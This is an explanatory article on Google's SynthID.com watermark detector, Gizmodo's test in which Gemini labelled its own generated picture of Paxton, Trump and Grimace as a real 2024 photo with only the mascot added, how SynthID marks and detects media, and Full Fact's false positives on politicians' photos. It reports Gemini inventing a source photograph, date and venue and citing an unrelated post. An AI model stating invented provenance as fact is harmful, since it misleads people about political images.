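# Google's website for detecting AI fakes and the test image that Gemini misjudged

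## What Google launched and what Gizmodo's test found

On 7 October 2026 Google opened SynthID.com, a website where anyone can upload an image, video or sound file to check whether it carries SynthID. SynthID is a signal that people can't see or hear, which Google and a few partner companies put into the media their AI tools produce. Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, built the tools that add and detect the signal.

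That same afternoon, Novak (2026), a writer for the technology site Gizmodo, reported a test of another Google product in *Google Launches New Website to Detect AI Fakes*. He had used Gemini, Google's AI model and chatbot, to make a picture of the Texas politician Ken Paxton, President Donald Trump and the McDonald's mascot Grimace on a golf course. When he uploaded the picture to Gemini, the chatbot correctly labelled it as AI-generated or edited, but then described it as a real photograph from 2024 with only Grimace added. No such photograph existed, and the new website was not involved in the error.

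### The website as it opened

Kohli (2026) announced the opening of SynthID.com on Google's company blog, in *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*. The site's checking tool, SynthID Detector, accepts most common file types. Tom's Guide's *Google just launched a free AI detector for music, videos, and images* lists JPG, PNG, WEBP, HEIC and GIF for pictures, MP4, MOV and WEBM for video, and MP3, WAV, AAC and M4A for sound. Checking is free, but visitors have to log in with a Google, OpenAI or Apple account, according to Engadget's *Google's AI detection website is now available*. The site is available worldwide, but only in English at launch.

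The site also allows only around ten checks a day, according to Engadget's *How to use Google's SynthID AI detection website*, which cites a Google spokesperson's remarks to the technology site Ars Technica. Google set the limit to keep people from using the results to work out how to remove the mark, for instance by altering an image bit by bit until the detector no longer finds anything.

At launch the detector covered media from Google and three SynthID partners, which are other companies whose AI tools add the mark: OpenAI, the chip maker Nvidia and the South Korean internet company Kakao. Apple is to join "soon", with no date given, and ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, has promised to add the mark to its output. Many popular image generators are missing. iAfrica's *Google Opens SynthID Detector Globally* lists Meta, Midjourney, Stability and xAI (the maker of the chatbot Grok) among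 the absent, along with the open-weight models that people download and run on their own computers. Search Engine Journal noted that Google states on the site, "This is not a general AI detector".

When the detector does find the mark in a file from Google's tools, the result panel reads "This media was made or edited with Google AI". The words "made or edited" matter a good deal for what follows. A holiday snapshot with a retouched sky and a scene that a model generated from nothing can both get this label, and the public site does not show which parts of an image are synthetic. (Google added a less certain verdict, "Unsure", on 15 October, after the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) showed it apparently genuine photographs that the site had flagged.)

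The Free Press Journal's *Google Opens SynthID Detector To All* reports that Google has marked over 180 billion images and videos and 240,000 years of audio. The SynthID checks in Search, the Gemini app and Chrome handle over one million requests a day. Some launch coverage, including Tom's Guide, gave 100 billion and 60,000 years instead, which are Google's figures from May 2026. The difference suggests that Google marked roughly 80 billion files in 141 days, or well over 500 million a day. That is several hundred new files for every check, and some checks will be of files that were never marked, but none of these figures measures accuracy.

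The public got access late and in stages. *Identifying AI-generated images with SynthID* (Gowal and Kohli, 2023) introduced the watermark on 29 August 2023 as a beta for a limited number of cloud customers who used Imagen, Google's image generator at the time. Those customers could choose whether to add the mark, according to *Google DeepMind has launched a watermarking tool for AI-generated images* (MIT Technology Review, 2023). On 20 May 2025, *SynthID Detector* (Kohli, 2025) presented a first checking portal and invited journalists, media professionals and researchers to join a waiting list. The portal was to check text, images, audio and video. Ordinary users got access on 20 November 2025, when *How we're bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app* (Kohli and Richardson, 2025) announced a check inside the chatbot, at first for images only. Video and audio followed. On 19 May 2026,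 *Making it easier to understand how content was created and edited* (Richardson and Kohli, 2026) announced the check in Search, with Chrome to follow over the coming weeks, and reported that people had already used the Gemini version 50 million times. In October 2026 the public gained a page that only looks for the watermark, without a chatbot, and that also recognises the marks in partners' files.

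### Four ways of judging an image

Someone who doubts that a picture is real can look for a watermark, read its content credentials, run it through an AI classifier or ask a chatbot. These methods rely on different evidence and fail in different ways, though news stories tend to call them all "AI detection".

A watermark here is a signal embedded in the pixels or sound of a file. A company has to add it when its tool makes or edits the file, and finding it later requires a matching detector. Because the signal is part of the picture, it travels with the picture. Gowal and Kohli reported that SynthID survives filters, changes of colour and brightness, and JPEG compression, but conceded that it is not foolproof against extreme manipulation. A watermark is evidence of provenance, meaning where a piece of media came from and how it has been changed since, which is a narrower question than whether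 an image is AI-generated. DeepMind's researchers insist on this distinction in their 2025 paper on SynthID for images, as PPC Land pointed out. This kind of detector can recognise files from participating companies but provides no information about other files.

Content credentials also record provenance, but they do it in metadata, which is stored with the picture and not in it. The metadata describes how the file was made and edited, and the company behind each tool signs its entry cryptographically, so that later tampering shows up as an error. The standard comes from an industry body, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), and the credentials themselves are often called C2PA. Unlike SynthID, credentials can record the origin of a real photograph. The camera app on Google's Pixel 10 phone, for example, attaches them when it takes a picture. Credentials are also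 easy to lose. Uploading a picture to a social network or converting it to another format can strip the metadata, as Business Standard's *Google SynthID* (2025) explained, and someone who wants to hide a picture's origin can remove it on purpose.

An AI classifier is a program that guesses from visual patterns whether an image is AI-generated. It doesn't look for a watermark, so in principle it can check images from any generator without the cooperation of whoever made them, but its guesses can be badly wrong. Novak (2026), in *That's Not Natalie Harp With President Trump. But Is It AI?*, tried two such tools in December on widely shared fake photographs of Trump kissing a woman on a golf course. ZeroGPT, which ranks high in Google's results for people who want to check an image, gave a rating of "93% real", and imagedetector.com also gave a verdict of real, with high confidence. But SynthID.com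 found a watermark from OpenAI's tools.

Many people ask a chatbot whether an image is real, but it is often hard to know what the answer is based on. In September, Novak (2026), in *That Photo of Donald Trump Kissing Natalie Harp Has One Big Problem*, showed several chatbots a fake of the same supposed scene. Anthropic's Claude listed evidence for a real photograph, including consistent lighting and anatomically correct hands. Microsoft's Copilot and OpenAI's ChatGPT gave similar answers. Gemini reported no SynthID watermark but added that the image might still be AI-generated, which was the most useful reply of the four. On a different fake, of Elon Musk at a state dinner, Grok said the picture was real and Copilot found too little evidence to decide.

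Gemini can combine several methods. It can check for watermarks and, since May 2026, read content credentials. Kohli and Richardson also wrote that Gemini would "use its own reasoning" to give users more context. Its answer may therefore mix the results of these checks with the language model's own commentary, without marking which is which. Its watermark check is also narrower than the website's. According to Google's help page *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio*, Gemini recognises only the marks from Google's own tools, so it can miss a ChatGPT picture that SynthID.com would flag.

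### The picture of Paxton, Trump and Grimace

Novak used Gemini to generate the whole picture, including Paxton, Trump, Grimace and the golf course behind them. The scene was absurd but not impossible, since Paxton and Trump are political allies and Trump appeared with Grimace in a McDonald's commercial in 2002.

Novak uploaded the test image to the Gemini chatbot without typing a question. The reply correctly described the image as artificially generated or edited. It also identified the two men and the golf course, and described Grimace as "inserted between them". Novak counts this part of the answer as correct, but one could be stricter, since "inserted" suggests that there is a genuine photograph underneath.

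Gemini's reply went on to say that the original photograph dated from March 2024, came from Trump International Golf Club in West Palm Beach, Florida, and showed Trump and Paxton without the mascot. When Novak asked for the original, Gemini linked to a Facebook post with a picture of the two men shaking hands. The post led to an article in the French-language edition of HuffPost. Neither the post nor the article contained anything close to the golf course scene.

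Gizmodo looked for a photograph of Paxton and Trump together with a golf course behind them and found none. The search cannot prove that no such photograph exists, and Novak qualifies the finding with "as far as we can tell." Gemini's statement would be false even if one did exist, because the claim was about the origin of this particular picture, which Gemini had generated.

The claim could not have come from a watermark reading either. The signal that the detector looks for holds no record of an earlier photograph, let alone a month and the name of a club. Those details came from the language model, which can produce specific, plausible statements that have no source. They also changed the meaning of the correct part of the reply. "Generated or edited" leaves open how much of a picture is fake, but a reader who trusted the rest of the reply would have concluded that Trump and Paxton really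 had posed together at that club in March 2024 and that only the mascot was fake. That is close to the worst way to be wrong about a political fake, because the reply presented the part that could mislead people as real and identified as fake only the part that nobody would believe.

Novak also tried other image generators, and one of the resulting images led him to include the new website in the test. Grok made this second version of the scene, which was cruder and had the plastic sheen common in low-quality AI images. Using a different account from the one that had made it, Novak asked Grok whether the image was AI-generated. The chatbot answered that the image almost certainly came from an image-generation model and gave Flux and Midjourney as examples, but it did not mention Grok.

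SynthID.com gave a different kind of answer for the Grok picture. It detected no SynthID watermark and rated the image as unlikely to have come from a SynthID partner. The result included a warning that the image might still have come from a company outside the scheme, or from a partner before it adopted the mark. All of this was accurate, because Grok's maker does not take part in SynthID and there was no mark to find. Novak was still uneasy, because he expects many people to take a missing watermark as a sign that a picture is real.

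Novak notes in brackets that he uploaded the picture to Gemini and "not the new SynthID.com website", so it is wrong to say that the website misjudged an AI image on its first day. The mistake is easy to make because the article's headline is about the website, the line beneath it is about Gemini, and both Google products deal with the same watermark.

The October test is also more consistent with Gizmodo's earlier praise for the Gemini check than it may seem. When the check was new, Gizmodo's *Those Viral Photos of Elon and Zuck Are AI* recommended it after Gemini had confirmed the watermark in a series of viral pictures of technology executives, and advised readers that a photo with the watermark is not real. Nothing in the October test contradicts a positive finding of that kind, because the error was in the account Gemini gave alongside it.

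### What the article leaves open

Gemini may not have run the watermark check. Google tells users to upload a file and then ask a verification question, such as "Is this AI-generated?", but Novak did not ask one. The sentences he quotes from the reply mention neither SynthID nor a watermark. The phrase "generated or edited" resembles Google's standard wording for a positive check, which is some evidence that the check ran. But Gemini could also have guessed this from the picture itself, which shows a McDonald's mascot between two politicians. If the check ran, Gemini got a sound result and added a made-up claim to it. If it did not, the correct part of the reply was also a guess, and the episode has no bearing on SynthID.

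In November 2025, Google began attaching content credentials to images from Nano Banana Pro, its image model at the time. These credentials can include an edit history. Gemini made up such a history for the test image, and an intact record might have shown that the picture was not made from an earlier photograph. Novak does not mention whether his file had credentials when he uploaded it, or whether Gemini looked for any.

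The article also omits the version of Gemini and the prompt that produced the picture. Novak says he switched accounts before asking Grok about the image, but he does not say whether he did the same for Gemini or opened a new chat. That could matter, because Lead Stories (2026), a fact-checking site, had found in July that Gemini could confuse its SynthID results for different images within the same chat. Novak also describes only one upload of the Gemini-made picture, so it is unclear whether the invented photograph was a fluke or something Gemini would usually produce.

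The article's text also quotes no verdict from SynthID.com on that picture, only the one on Grok's version. Novak introduces the site as one way to confirm that the scene is fake, and it should work because Google's image tools add the mark to everything they make.

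## How a SynthID watermark is added to an image and read back

Google's image tools add the watermark in a separate step, after the image model has finished the picture. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes that step, the training behind it, and tests of whether the mark could still be detected after marked pictures were altered in dozens of ways.

To make Novak's golf-course picture, for example, Gemini's image model first produced a complete picture without a watermark. A neural network called the encoder then made a copy with very slightly different pixel values, and Novak received only this marked copy. People can't see the differences. The pattern of the differences depends on the picture's content, so Google's images don't all carry the same stamp.

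Pictures usually change as people share them. Social networks compress the files to save space, and people take screenshots, crop them and add captions. These changes also alter pixels, sometimes by more than the encoder did when it added the watermark.

When somebody uploads what is left of the image to a checking tool, a second network, the decoder, computes a score from the pixels. The decoder doesn't have the original picture or the prompt for comparison, which researchers call blind watermarking. A score above a threshold counts as a detection. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases the number of missed watermarks.

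### Why Google marks finished pictures

Google DeepMind decided against building the watermark into the image models themselves, mostly for practical reasons. Some researchers do this by hiding a watermark in the random noise from which many image models start, and a few of these methods cause no loss of quality.

Google has many image models and keeps replacing them. A watermark built into the generation process depends on one model's design, so a new model can require a new watermark and another detector. An encoder that marks finished images works with every model. Gowal and colleagues think that watermarking can only help against misinformation if a company marks everything it generates in the same way, or nearly so. A separate encoder also suits a large organisation, because engineers can update the watermark or switch it off without changing the image model. And Google can offer the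 encoder to other companies without knowing how their models work.

Reading the mark also has to take little computation. Some methods that add the mark during generation require the detector to run the image model's process in reverse, which is slow. Gowal and colleagues expect detection to run several orders of magnitude more often than marking, as social networks and search engines begin to automatically scan most of what people share. Google's public figures so far show several hundred newly marked files for every check, but these are only the checks that people request in Search, Gemini and Chrome.

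The encoder can't start until the picture is complete, which adds a delay that the team tries to keep to a single-digit percentage of the generation time. Changing a finished picture also damages it slightly, but researchers can easily measure the damage by comparing the two versions. Methods that add the watermark during generation may instead make a model's pictures less varied, which is very hard to test for.

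The choice also means that the detector has to keep recognising marks from old encoders for as long as Google wants to identify the pictures that carry them, because nobody can recall pictures already in circulation. The team can improve the decoder at any time, but it can't remove an encoder's weaknesses from pictures already marked.

### What the two networks learn

DeepMind trains the encoder and the decoder as a pair. In the paper's notation, $x$ is a picture, $f$ is the encoder and $f(x)$ is the marked copy. The decoder $g$ returns +1 for "watermark present" and −1 for "no watermark". The Greek letter $\tau$ (tau) stands for an everyday edit, such as a crop or a round of compression, which the training program picks at random. The researchers want the $f$ and $g$ that solve

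$$\min_{f,g}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\tau}\big[\,\ell(g(\tau(f(x))),+1)+\ell(g(\tau(x)),-1)\,\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad d(x,f(x))\le\varepsilon$$

Here $\ell$ is a penalty for wrong answers, and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over many pictures and many edits. In the first term, the encoder marks $x$, the edit $\tau$ alters the result, and there is a penalty unless the decoder returns +1. In the second term, the same kind of edit alters an unmarked picture, and there is a penalty unless the decoder returns −1. Without the second term, a decoder that returned +1 for everything would incur no penalty.

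Training applies the same edits, such as JPEG compression and cropping, to marked and unmarked images. The encoder isn't rewarded for a pattern that compression wipes out, so it learns to make patterns that last. The decoder can't succeed by treating every compressed or cropped file as marked, because some of those files are unmarked.

The condition at the end of the formula limits the visible change. The quantity $d(x,f(x))$ is the difference a person would perceive between the original and the marked copy, and $\varepsilon$ is the largest difference the researchers accept. A larger $\varepsilon$ allows a stronger pattern, which is easier for the decoder to find but also easier for people to notice. Nobody has a formula for $d$ that reliably matches human eyesight, so the team relies on people for the final judgement.

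In practice, training uses a graded penalty, because a right-or-wrong score doesn't show which small changes to the network would help. In the formula, marked and unmarked pictures also come from the same pool, but in reality the marked ones come from AI tools and the others can be anything, including ordinary photographs. The researchers correct for this after training, when they set the threshold for a chosen rate of false positives.

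The formula rewards good average performance over randomly chosen edits, but an attacker chooses edits on purpose. Gowal and colleagues consider it impossible to make a watermark perfectly secure against deliberate removal or forgery.

### The message inside the mark

The watermark described so far can only be detected as present or absent. SynthID can also carry a payload, a hidden message made of bits. The encoder then takes both the picture $x$ and a message $c$, and the decoder has to recover each bit of $c$ after the random edit. Google can use the message to tell apart the models, users and outside companies that rely on the same watermark.

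SynthID-O, the variant that Google offers to partners, stores 136 bits in an image of 512 by 512 pixels. That is enough for more than 10<sup>40</sup> different serial numbers, but only 17 characters of text at the usual eight bits per character.

Many other watermarking systems have no separate signal for "watermark present". Their detectors compare the recovered message with one that they expect and count the matching bits. DeepMind trained detection and message recovery as separate tasks, and the paper's own measurements support the decision. After combinations of edits at full strength, SynthID-O's dedicated detection score found 98.06% of marked pictures. When the researchers counted matching bits instead, the figure fell to about 92%. (Both figures allow for one false positive in a thousand.)

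The message is more fragile. Across everyday edits of random strength, the decoder read 99.59% of the bits correctly, an average of about half a wrong bit out of 136 per picture. Even one wrong bit spoils a serial number. After the strongest combinations of edits, the decoder read 89.46% correctly, leaving roughly 14 wrong bits. Redundant coding, which spreads the same information over extra bits, can repair some of these errors but leaves less room for the message. The researchers switched off all such correction for the comparison. A badly damaged picture may therefore still test clearly positive for a watermark when the decoder can no longer identify which company's tool made it.

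### Invisible, robust or informative

Gowal and colleagues describe a three-way trade-off between invisibility, robustness and payload. A visible mark can be very robust and carry a large payload. For example, a large bar code printed across Trump's face would hold a long message and survive almost any crop or compression. Achieving both with an invisible mark is difficult.

The watermark is hardest to hide in images with little detail. Changes to individual pixels are invisible in a photograph of a gravel path but can show up as speckles on a logo with two flat colours and a white background. The team had particular trouble with logos, black-and-white images, pixel art, sparse drawings and slow gradients such as an evening sky. Standard research collections contain few such images, but users of image generators often ask for them.

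When a family photo passes through three group chats, each app may shrink and compress the file again, and someone may straighten the horizon or add a filter. A robust watermark is strong enough, and spread widely enough, for some of it to remain after these changes. The instructions on SynthID.com reflect this. According to Search Engine Journal's *Google Opens Its SynthID Watermark Detector To The Public*, the site asks visitors to upload the best-quality copy they have.

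The payload uses the same limited space, so a longer hidden message leaves the encoder less room to protect each bit, unless the encoder makes the mark more visible. Similarly, twenty digits engraved inside a ring have to be smaller than two would be, and they wear away sooner.

The researchers note that leaving some content unmarked can improve the balance considerably, because an encoder whose watermark must stay invisible even on a nearly blank image has to mark every image more weakly. Google accepts a similar gap in Google Photos, where the Reimagine feature uses generative AI to change part of a photo. Google's *We're bringing SynthID to Reimagine in Magic Editor* (2025) says that some edits, such as changing the colour of a small flower in the background, may be too small for SynthID to label and detect.

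### Whether people can see the mark

Gowal and colleagues found that pixel-by-pixel software comparisons of two pictures are a poor guide to what people notice. VideoSeal-0.0 and TrustMark-Q, two watermarking methods from other companies, scored well on these automatic measures but badly with human viewers. The software tends to miss small flaws that a person sees immediately.

During development, the team tested whether its own members could see the watermark. They were shown the original and the marked copy side by side in random order and had to pick the marked one. They could zoom in, many of the images were hard cases, and they had learned over time what the marks of particular versions looked like. The team aimed for a success rate between 40% and 60%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

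Outside raters had a more realistic task, since people who come across a picture online have no original to compare it with. The raters saw one picture at a time, marked or unmarked, and looked for visible flaws ("artifacts" in the paper). Image generators produce flaws of their own, so the relevant measure is how much more often raters reported flaws in marked pictures than in unmarked ones.

The researchers collected 10,000 ratings for SynthID-O and for each of its competitors, half of them for watermarked pictures. Imagen generated the 1,000 test pictures, four for each prompt, in 25 categories, including logos, line drawings, blurred street scenes and imitation historical photographs. Ten other pictures had obvious flaws, and the researchers discarded the ratings of anyone who spotted fewer than 70% of these flawed pictures.

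SynthID-O added the fewest visible flaws, followed by VideoSeal-1.0, InvisMark and WAM. StegaStamp, an older method from 2020, added the most. The team calls a watermark invisible if the raters' results show no statistically significant difference between marked and unmarked pictures. That standard is sensible, but with 5,000 ratings on each side, a mark that spoiled one picture in several hundred would probably still pass.

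### How well the mark survives

For the robustness benchmark, the researchers took 10,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard research collection, watermarked them with each method and then applied 30 common edits. The edits fall into six groups: colour changes, noise, overlays such as text and logos, loss of quality, spatial changes and combinations of several edits. Each edit had to be one that ordinary people can make with a phone or an app, and had to leave the picture recognisable and in reasonable condition. They applied every edit twice, once at a random strength and once at its most severe setting.

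The competitors, which also mark finished pictures, were StegaStamp, Microsoft's InvisMark, two versions of Adobe's TrustMark, Meta's WAM, and two versions of Meta's VideoSeal, which is designed mainly for video. The researchers gave each method one threshold for all edits, because a real detector has no information about what happened to a file. They set it so that, averaged over the edits at full strength, one unmarked picture in a thousand would count as marked, which is the false positive rate of 0.1%. They criticise earlier studies for adjusting the threshold to suit each kind of edit, which makes a watermark look tougher than it would be in use.

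Share of marked pictures that each method detected, at a false positive rate of 0.1%:

| Method | All edits, random strength | All edits, full strength | Combined edits, full strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| SynthID-O | 99.98% | 99.72% | 98.06% |
| WAM | 90.62% | 83.37% | 55.96% |
| VideoSeal-1.0 | 88.87% | 76.89% | 31.38% |
| TrustMark-Q | 79.02% | 68.87% | 21.72% |
| VideoSeal-0.0 | 78.91% | 61.91% | 29.05% |
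| StegaStamp | 72.57% | 66.79% | 27.83% |
| InvisMark | 70.41% | 60.53% | 7.89% |
| TrustMark-P | 66.74% | 54.68% | 4.76% |

(Ties between scores left a narrow range for some of the competitors. The table gives the top of each range.)

Every method found practically all the marks on unedited pictures, so the differences between methods come entirely from the edits. SynthID-O missed about two in 10,000 marked pictures when the edits were applied at random strength, and 28 in 10,000 at full strength. Combinations of edits were the hardest group, with 194 misses per 10,000.

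The choice of edits partly explains the size of SynthID's lead. StegaStamp found at least 99.7% of marks after colour changes, noise, overlays and loss of quality, even at full strength, but only around 15% after spatial changes. Its developers seem to have prepared it for some kinds of damage and not others. DeepMind chose the edits itself and treats the same kind of list as central to training, so the benchmark partly measures how well other teams anticipated DeepMind's idea of everyday use. Still, anyone can make these edits on a phone in seconds, and a mark that doesn't survive them isn't much use online.

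Image size could also have given SynthID-O an unfair advantage, because the main test used its own format of 512 by 512 pixels, while most of the other methods work at 256 by 256. The researchers therefore repeated the test at the size each method normally works at and at the photographs' original sizes. SynthID-O still did best both times, and its lead over the next best method was slightly larger at the original sizes.

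A more serious gap is that the robustness test used only photographs, which the researchers chose because realistic pictures are the most likely source of misinformation. They also report that a watermark can be fragile in logos, drawings and other sparse images, which they included only in the test with human raters. The detection rates in the table may therefore be too high for sparse images.

The figures also describe SynthID-O, not SynthID.com. The website has to recognise marks from Google's own version of the system and from its partners, in files edited any number of times, with whatever threshold Google has chosen. A visitor can't assume that the site has a 99.98% chance of finding a mark.

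### What a detected mark says about a picture

Leaving false positives aside, a detected mark means that a tool with SynthID produced or changed the file at some point. The result panel on SynthID.com adds that the media "may have been edited further since then", as Search Engine Journal reported. Because the mark is robust, it will often survive if someone generates a picture with Google's tools and later changes it by hand in an ordinary photo editor, but it contains no information about those later changes.

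The public result also doesn't show whether an AI tool made the whole picture or only part of it. In 2025 Kohli wrote that the first portal would highlight the areas of an image most likely to carry the watermark. However, an encoder takes a whole picture as its input, so a tool that passes a retouched photograph through it may mark genuine pixels along with the new ones, and the portal could highlight both. Reimagine may work differently, since Google's warning about small edits suggests that its mark covers only the changed area. Gowal and colleagues list the handling of "fractional watermarks", where only part of a file carries the mark, among the tasks for future work.

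If Google's own version holds about as much as SynthID-O, its payload has room for about 17 characters, too few for Gemini's story about the golf-course picture. The name "Trump International Golf Club" alone has 29. A payload could in principle be a reference number for a longer record stored elsewhere, but the paper describes more modest uses.

### Video and sound

SynthID marks video in the same way as still images. Google DeepMind's *Watermarking AI-generated text and video with SynthID* (2024) explains that the company adds the mark to the pixels of every frame. A short excerpt or a single frame can therefore carry a mark. Google DeepMind's *SynthID*, a description of the whole toolkit, lists a changed frame rate among the edits that the mark can survive. Marking causes less delay for a video than for a still image, because the encoder can work on the first part of a clip while the model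 generates the rest.

For sound, SynthID converts the recording into a spectrogram, a two-dimensional chart of how strong each frequency is over time. It adds the mark to the chart, then converts the chart back into sound, keeping the mark inaudible. Google DeepMind reports that the mark withstands added noise, MP3 compression and changes in speed.

(Text is the exception. SynthID marks it during generation, by slightly shifting the probabilities with which a language model picks its next words.)

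The detector can also give more precise answers for sound than the public site gives for images, because it can examine a recording piece by piece. A video's soundtrack and frames carry separate watermarks. According to PPC Land, Gemini can report a watermark in the audio between the tenth and twentieth seconds and none in the picture. One might expect that result from real footage with a few sentences of synthetic voice-over.

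## How the detector reaches a verdict and why it sometimes flags real photos

Google sets the decoder score above which SynthID.com reports a watermark. The decoder scores genuine photographs too, and if people check enough of them, a few will exceed that threshold. Within days of the launch, Full Fact found five apparently genuine pictures from British politicians' accounts that the website labelled as made or edited with Google AI.

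### Where Google draws the line

Engineers judge a detector by its true positive rate, which is the share of watermarked files it flags, and its false positive rate, which is the share of unmarked files it flags by mistake. A perfect detector would have rates of 100% and zero, but in practice the scores it gives to marked and unmarked files overlap. Heavy editing can remove most of a picture's watermark, and an ordinary photograph may contain a texture that resembles the pattern the decoder learned to find.

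Suppose a decoder gives scores from 0 to 100 to 10,000 watermarked pictures, many of them badly damaged, and 10,000 ordinary photographs. With the threshold at 50, it might miss 200 of the watermarked pictures and flag 10 of the photographs. Lowering the threshold to 40 might cut the misses to 100 but increase the false alarms to 60. Raising it to 60 might leave only one false alarm but increase the misses to 500. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. To reduce both, Google would need a better decoder or a stronger watermark, or visitors would have to upload cleaner copies.

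Researchers usually choose a threshold by first deciding what false positive rate they will accept, for example one in 10,000, according to the survey *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (2025). They then work out how unmarked images score and set the threshold so that only that share of them scores higher. DeepMind sets SynthID's threshold the same way.

Gowal and colleagues warn against calculating a detector's false positive rate from a formula, for instance by treating each bit of the hidden message as a fair coin toss. Some teams take this shortcut because, when the rate is very low, it takes thousands of unmarked images to produce a handful of false alarms. But real detectors' bits usually don't behave like fair coins, so the calculated rates can be misleading. DeepMind instead counts errors on large image collections. In its benchmark of 10,000 photographs, a rate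 of 0.1% meant about ten false alarms for each kind of edit, on average.

Even a false positive rate measured by counting can change on new pictures. *Latent Watermarks under Generative Editing* (2026) tested this for several watermarking methods, not including SynthID. It set thresholds that about 1% of 100 unmarked images exceeded, then applied them to 500 new images. The false positive rate was 1.7% for Tree-Ring and 2.8% for HSQR. The small number of images probably explains part of the change, since each threshold depends on the one or two highest scores among the hundred. Google can use far larger collections. But people also upload scanned leaflets, screenshots and phone pictures that the camera software has already sharpened, and even if the average rate is 0.1%, the rate for one kind of picture can be much higher.

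### When the system should abstain

With a single threshold, a picture that scores just above the line gets the same verdict as one that scores far above it. Gowal and colleagues favour a method that can also abstain when the evidence is unclear. It uses conformal p-values, which compare an uploaded picture's score with the scores of pictures whose status the researchers already know.

The first comparison is with $n$ unmarked pictures that the researchers have set aside for the purpose:

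$$\rho_0=\frac{1+\text{number of unmarked pictures that score at least as high as the upload}}{n+1}$$

The extra 1 on each line stands for the upload itself. If $n$ is 9,999 and four of the unmarked pictures score as high as the upload, $\rho_0$ (rho) is 5 in 10,000, or 0.05%. A system with a limit of 0.1% would flag the upload because that is below the limit. If 29 unmarked pictures scored as high, $\rho_0$ would be 0.3% and the system would not flag it.

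A $\rho_0$ of 0.05% means that 0.05% of unmarked pictures score this high. It does not mean there is a 99.95% chance that the picture has a watermark, because that chance also depends on how many unmarked pictures people upload.

A matching figure, $\rho_1$, is the share of pictures in a marked collection that score as low as the upload. Suppose an upload has a $\rho_0$ of 0.3% and a $\rho_1$ of 2%. Its score is unusual for an unmarked picture and somewhat low for a marked one, but with limits of 0.1% on both kinds of error, the system can't rule out either explanation, so it should abstain. Abstaining more often can keep both false positives and false negatives low, but it leaves more visitors without an answer.

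Engineers can update a running service by changing the comparison pictures, without retraining the decoder. For example, they can add phone photographs of a kind that has caused false alarms. They can also include edited copies of the same picture, so that the comparison covers compression and cropping. In theory, including edited copies weakens the guarantee, from a false positive rate of at most 0.1% to at most 0.2%, but the researchers never saw this happen in practice. The guarantee also assumes that the comparison pictures resemble the ones people upload. Gowal and colleagues describe this as a way to run SynthID at scale, but don't give the public website's settings.

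### What visitors and professionals see

At launch the public site reduced the score to "SynthID was detected" or "SynthID was not detected". The professional version, which Full Fact and other media organisations already had, includes a confidence rating for the likelihood that someone made or edited the image with AI, and a heatmap that shows where the detector found a watermark.

The general public got a less nuanced verdict in October 2026 than a few cloud customers had in 2023. The first version of the detector, which those customers used, showed a green tick for a detected watermark, a grey cross for none and a yellow triangle for "possibly detected", which Google DeepMind (2023) advised customers to treat with caution. The Gemini app can also return an unclear result. According to Google's help page, this often happens because the picture has too little detail to hold a watermark or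 because the edit was probably too small.

The FAQ on SynthID.com was worded more cautiously than the verdicts. According to Search Engine Journal, Google warns there that "no signal is completely robust" and recommends collecting several pieces of evidence before making a decision. Google also acknowledges that "in very rare cases" the tool can react to files that have no watermark.

### Five politicians' photographs

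Full Fact had used the professional version almost every day for several months to monitor images posted by politicians and election candidates. The tool helped the charity identify pictures that appeared to be AI-generated, but it also flagged some that looked genuine. When the public site opened, the charity ran some of the genuine-looking images through it, and it labelled five "made or edited with Google AI".

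Two of the pictures were from April. Niamh Salkeld, a Plaid Cymru candidate who later won a seat in the Welsh parliament, had posted one of herself and supporters holding campaign posters. Full Fact at first assumed somebody had lightly edited it, but her team insisted it involved no AI. Stephen Thompson, a Scottish National Party councillor in Dumfries and Galloway, had posted a photo of supporters in a car park. He replied that he "didn't edit it at all (knowingly)" and had posted it from his iPhone.

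The third picture appeared in June on an account for Jennie, the guide dog of the Liberal Democrat MP Steve Darling. The staff member who runs the account denied using AI or any other editing software on Jennie's pictures. Two Labour MPs posted the others in August. Kirsteen Sullivan's showed an event in a church, and Nadia Whittome's showed her on a tram. Sullivan told Full Fact that no AI was involved, and Whittome's team said that "absolutely no AI was used to create that image".

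The professional version made the results harder to explain. It reported "high confidence" that Thompson's picture involved AI, and its heatmap highlighted the trees behind the group. In the picture of Jennie, it located the watermark in a seemingly random patch of grass. Neither area looks like an edit meant to mislead voters. Trees and grass are both full of fine, irregular detail, in which the decoder may have detected a watermark that wasn't there. But someone could also have used an AI tool to remove litter from the grass, and the heatmap can't show which happened. Two pictures are too few to establish a pattern.

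Full Fact calls the five cases "likely false positives" because it could not completely rule out a minor AI edit, such as brightening, that the people who posted the pictures didn't know about. This is a real possibility, because many people no longer think of an automatic "enhance" button as AI, and a picture may pass through several phones before it reaches a politician's account. If someone had edited the picture on one of those phones with a Google tool that adds SynthID, the detector would be right even though the politician was honest. But Thompson's iPhone doesn't by itself explain his result, because the label named Google AI and the detector didn't yet cover Apple's tools.

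Two things suggest that at least some of the flags were mistakes. First, if every flag were correct, five unconnected people would all have had to miss or forget an AI edit. Second, Google did not defend the original verdicts. Its spokesperson mentioned occasional false positives, and the company told Full Fact that the examples had led it to speed up an update to reduce them. The mix-ups that Lead Stories found in Gemini cannot explain these flags, because Full Fact used the detector itself.

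### The "Unsure" verdict

Google released the update to both the public and professional versions on 15 October, a few days after Full Fact first contacted the company. When Full Fact checked the five images again, the public site rated all of them "Unsure". According to a new message, the detector could not determine whether a SynthID partner's AI had made the image, and the edit might have been very small or the image might have been tampered with.

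The new verdict is a clear improvement for the five politicians because it no longer states as fact that they used AI. But both of the reasons it gives involve somebody altering the picture, so a suspicious reader could easily take "Unsure" to mean "fake". It leaves out the explanation that Full Fact considers likely, which is that the photograph has no watermark and the detector made a mistake.

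A Google spokesperson said the verdict is meant to communicate confidence levels more clearly when the tool picks up ambiguous or faint indicators. This explanation doesn't fit Thompson's photograph well, because the professional version had earlier rated it with high confidence. Either that rating was too confident or Google has since changed what counts as a strong signal, and Google has not explained which.

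Unless Google also improved the decoder, the update must have made the site miss some real watermarks. If the site now requires a higher score before it reports a detection, some pictures with faint watermarks will move to "Unsure" along with the false alarms. Full Fact rechecked only the five disputed images, so its results can't show how many genuine detections were lost.

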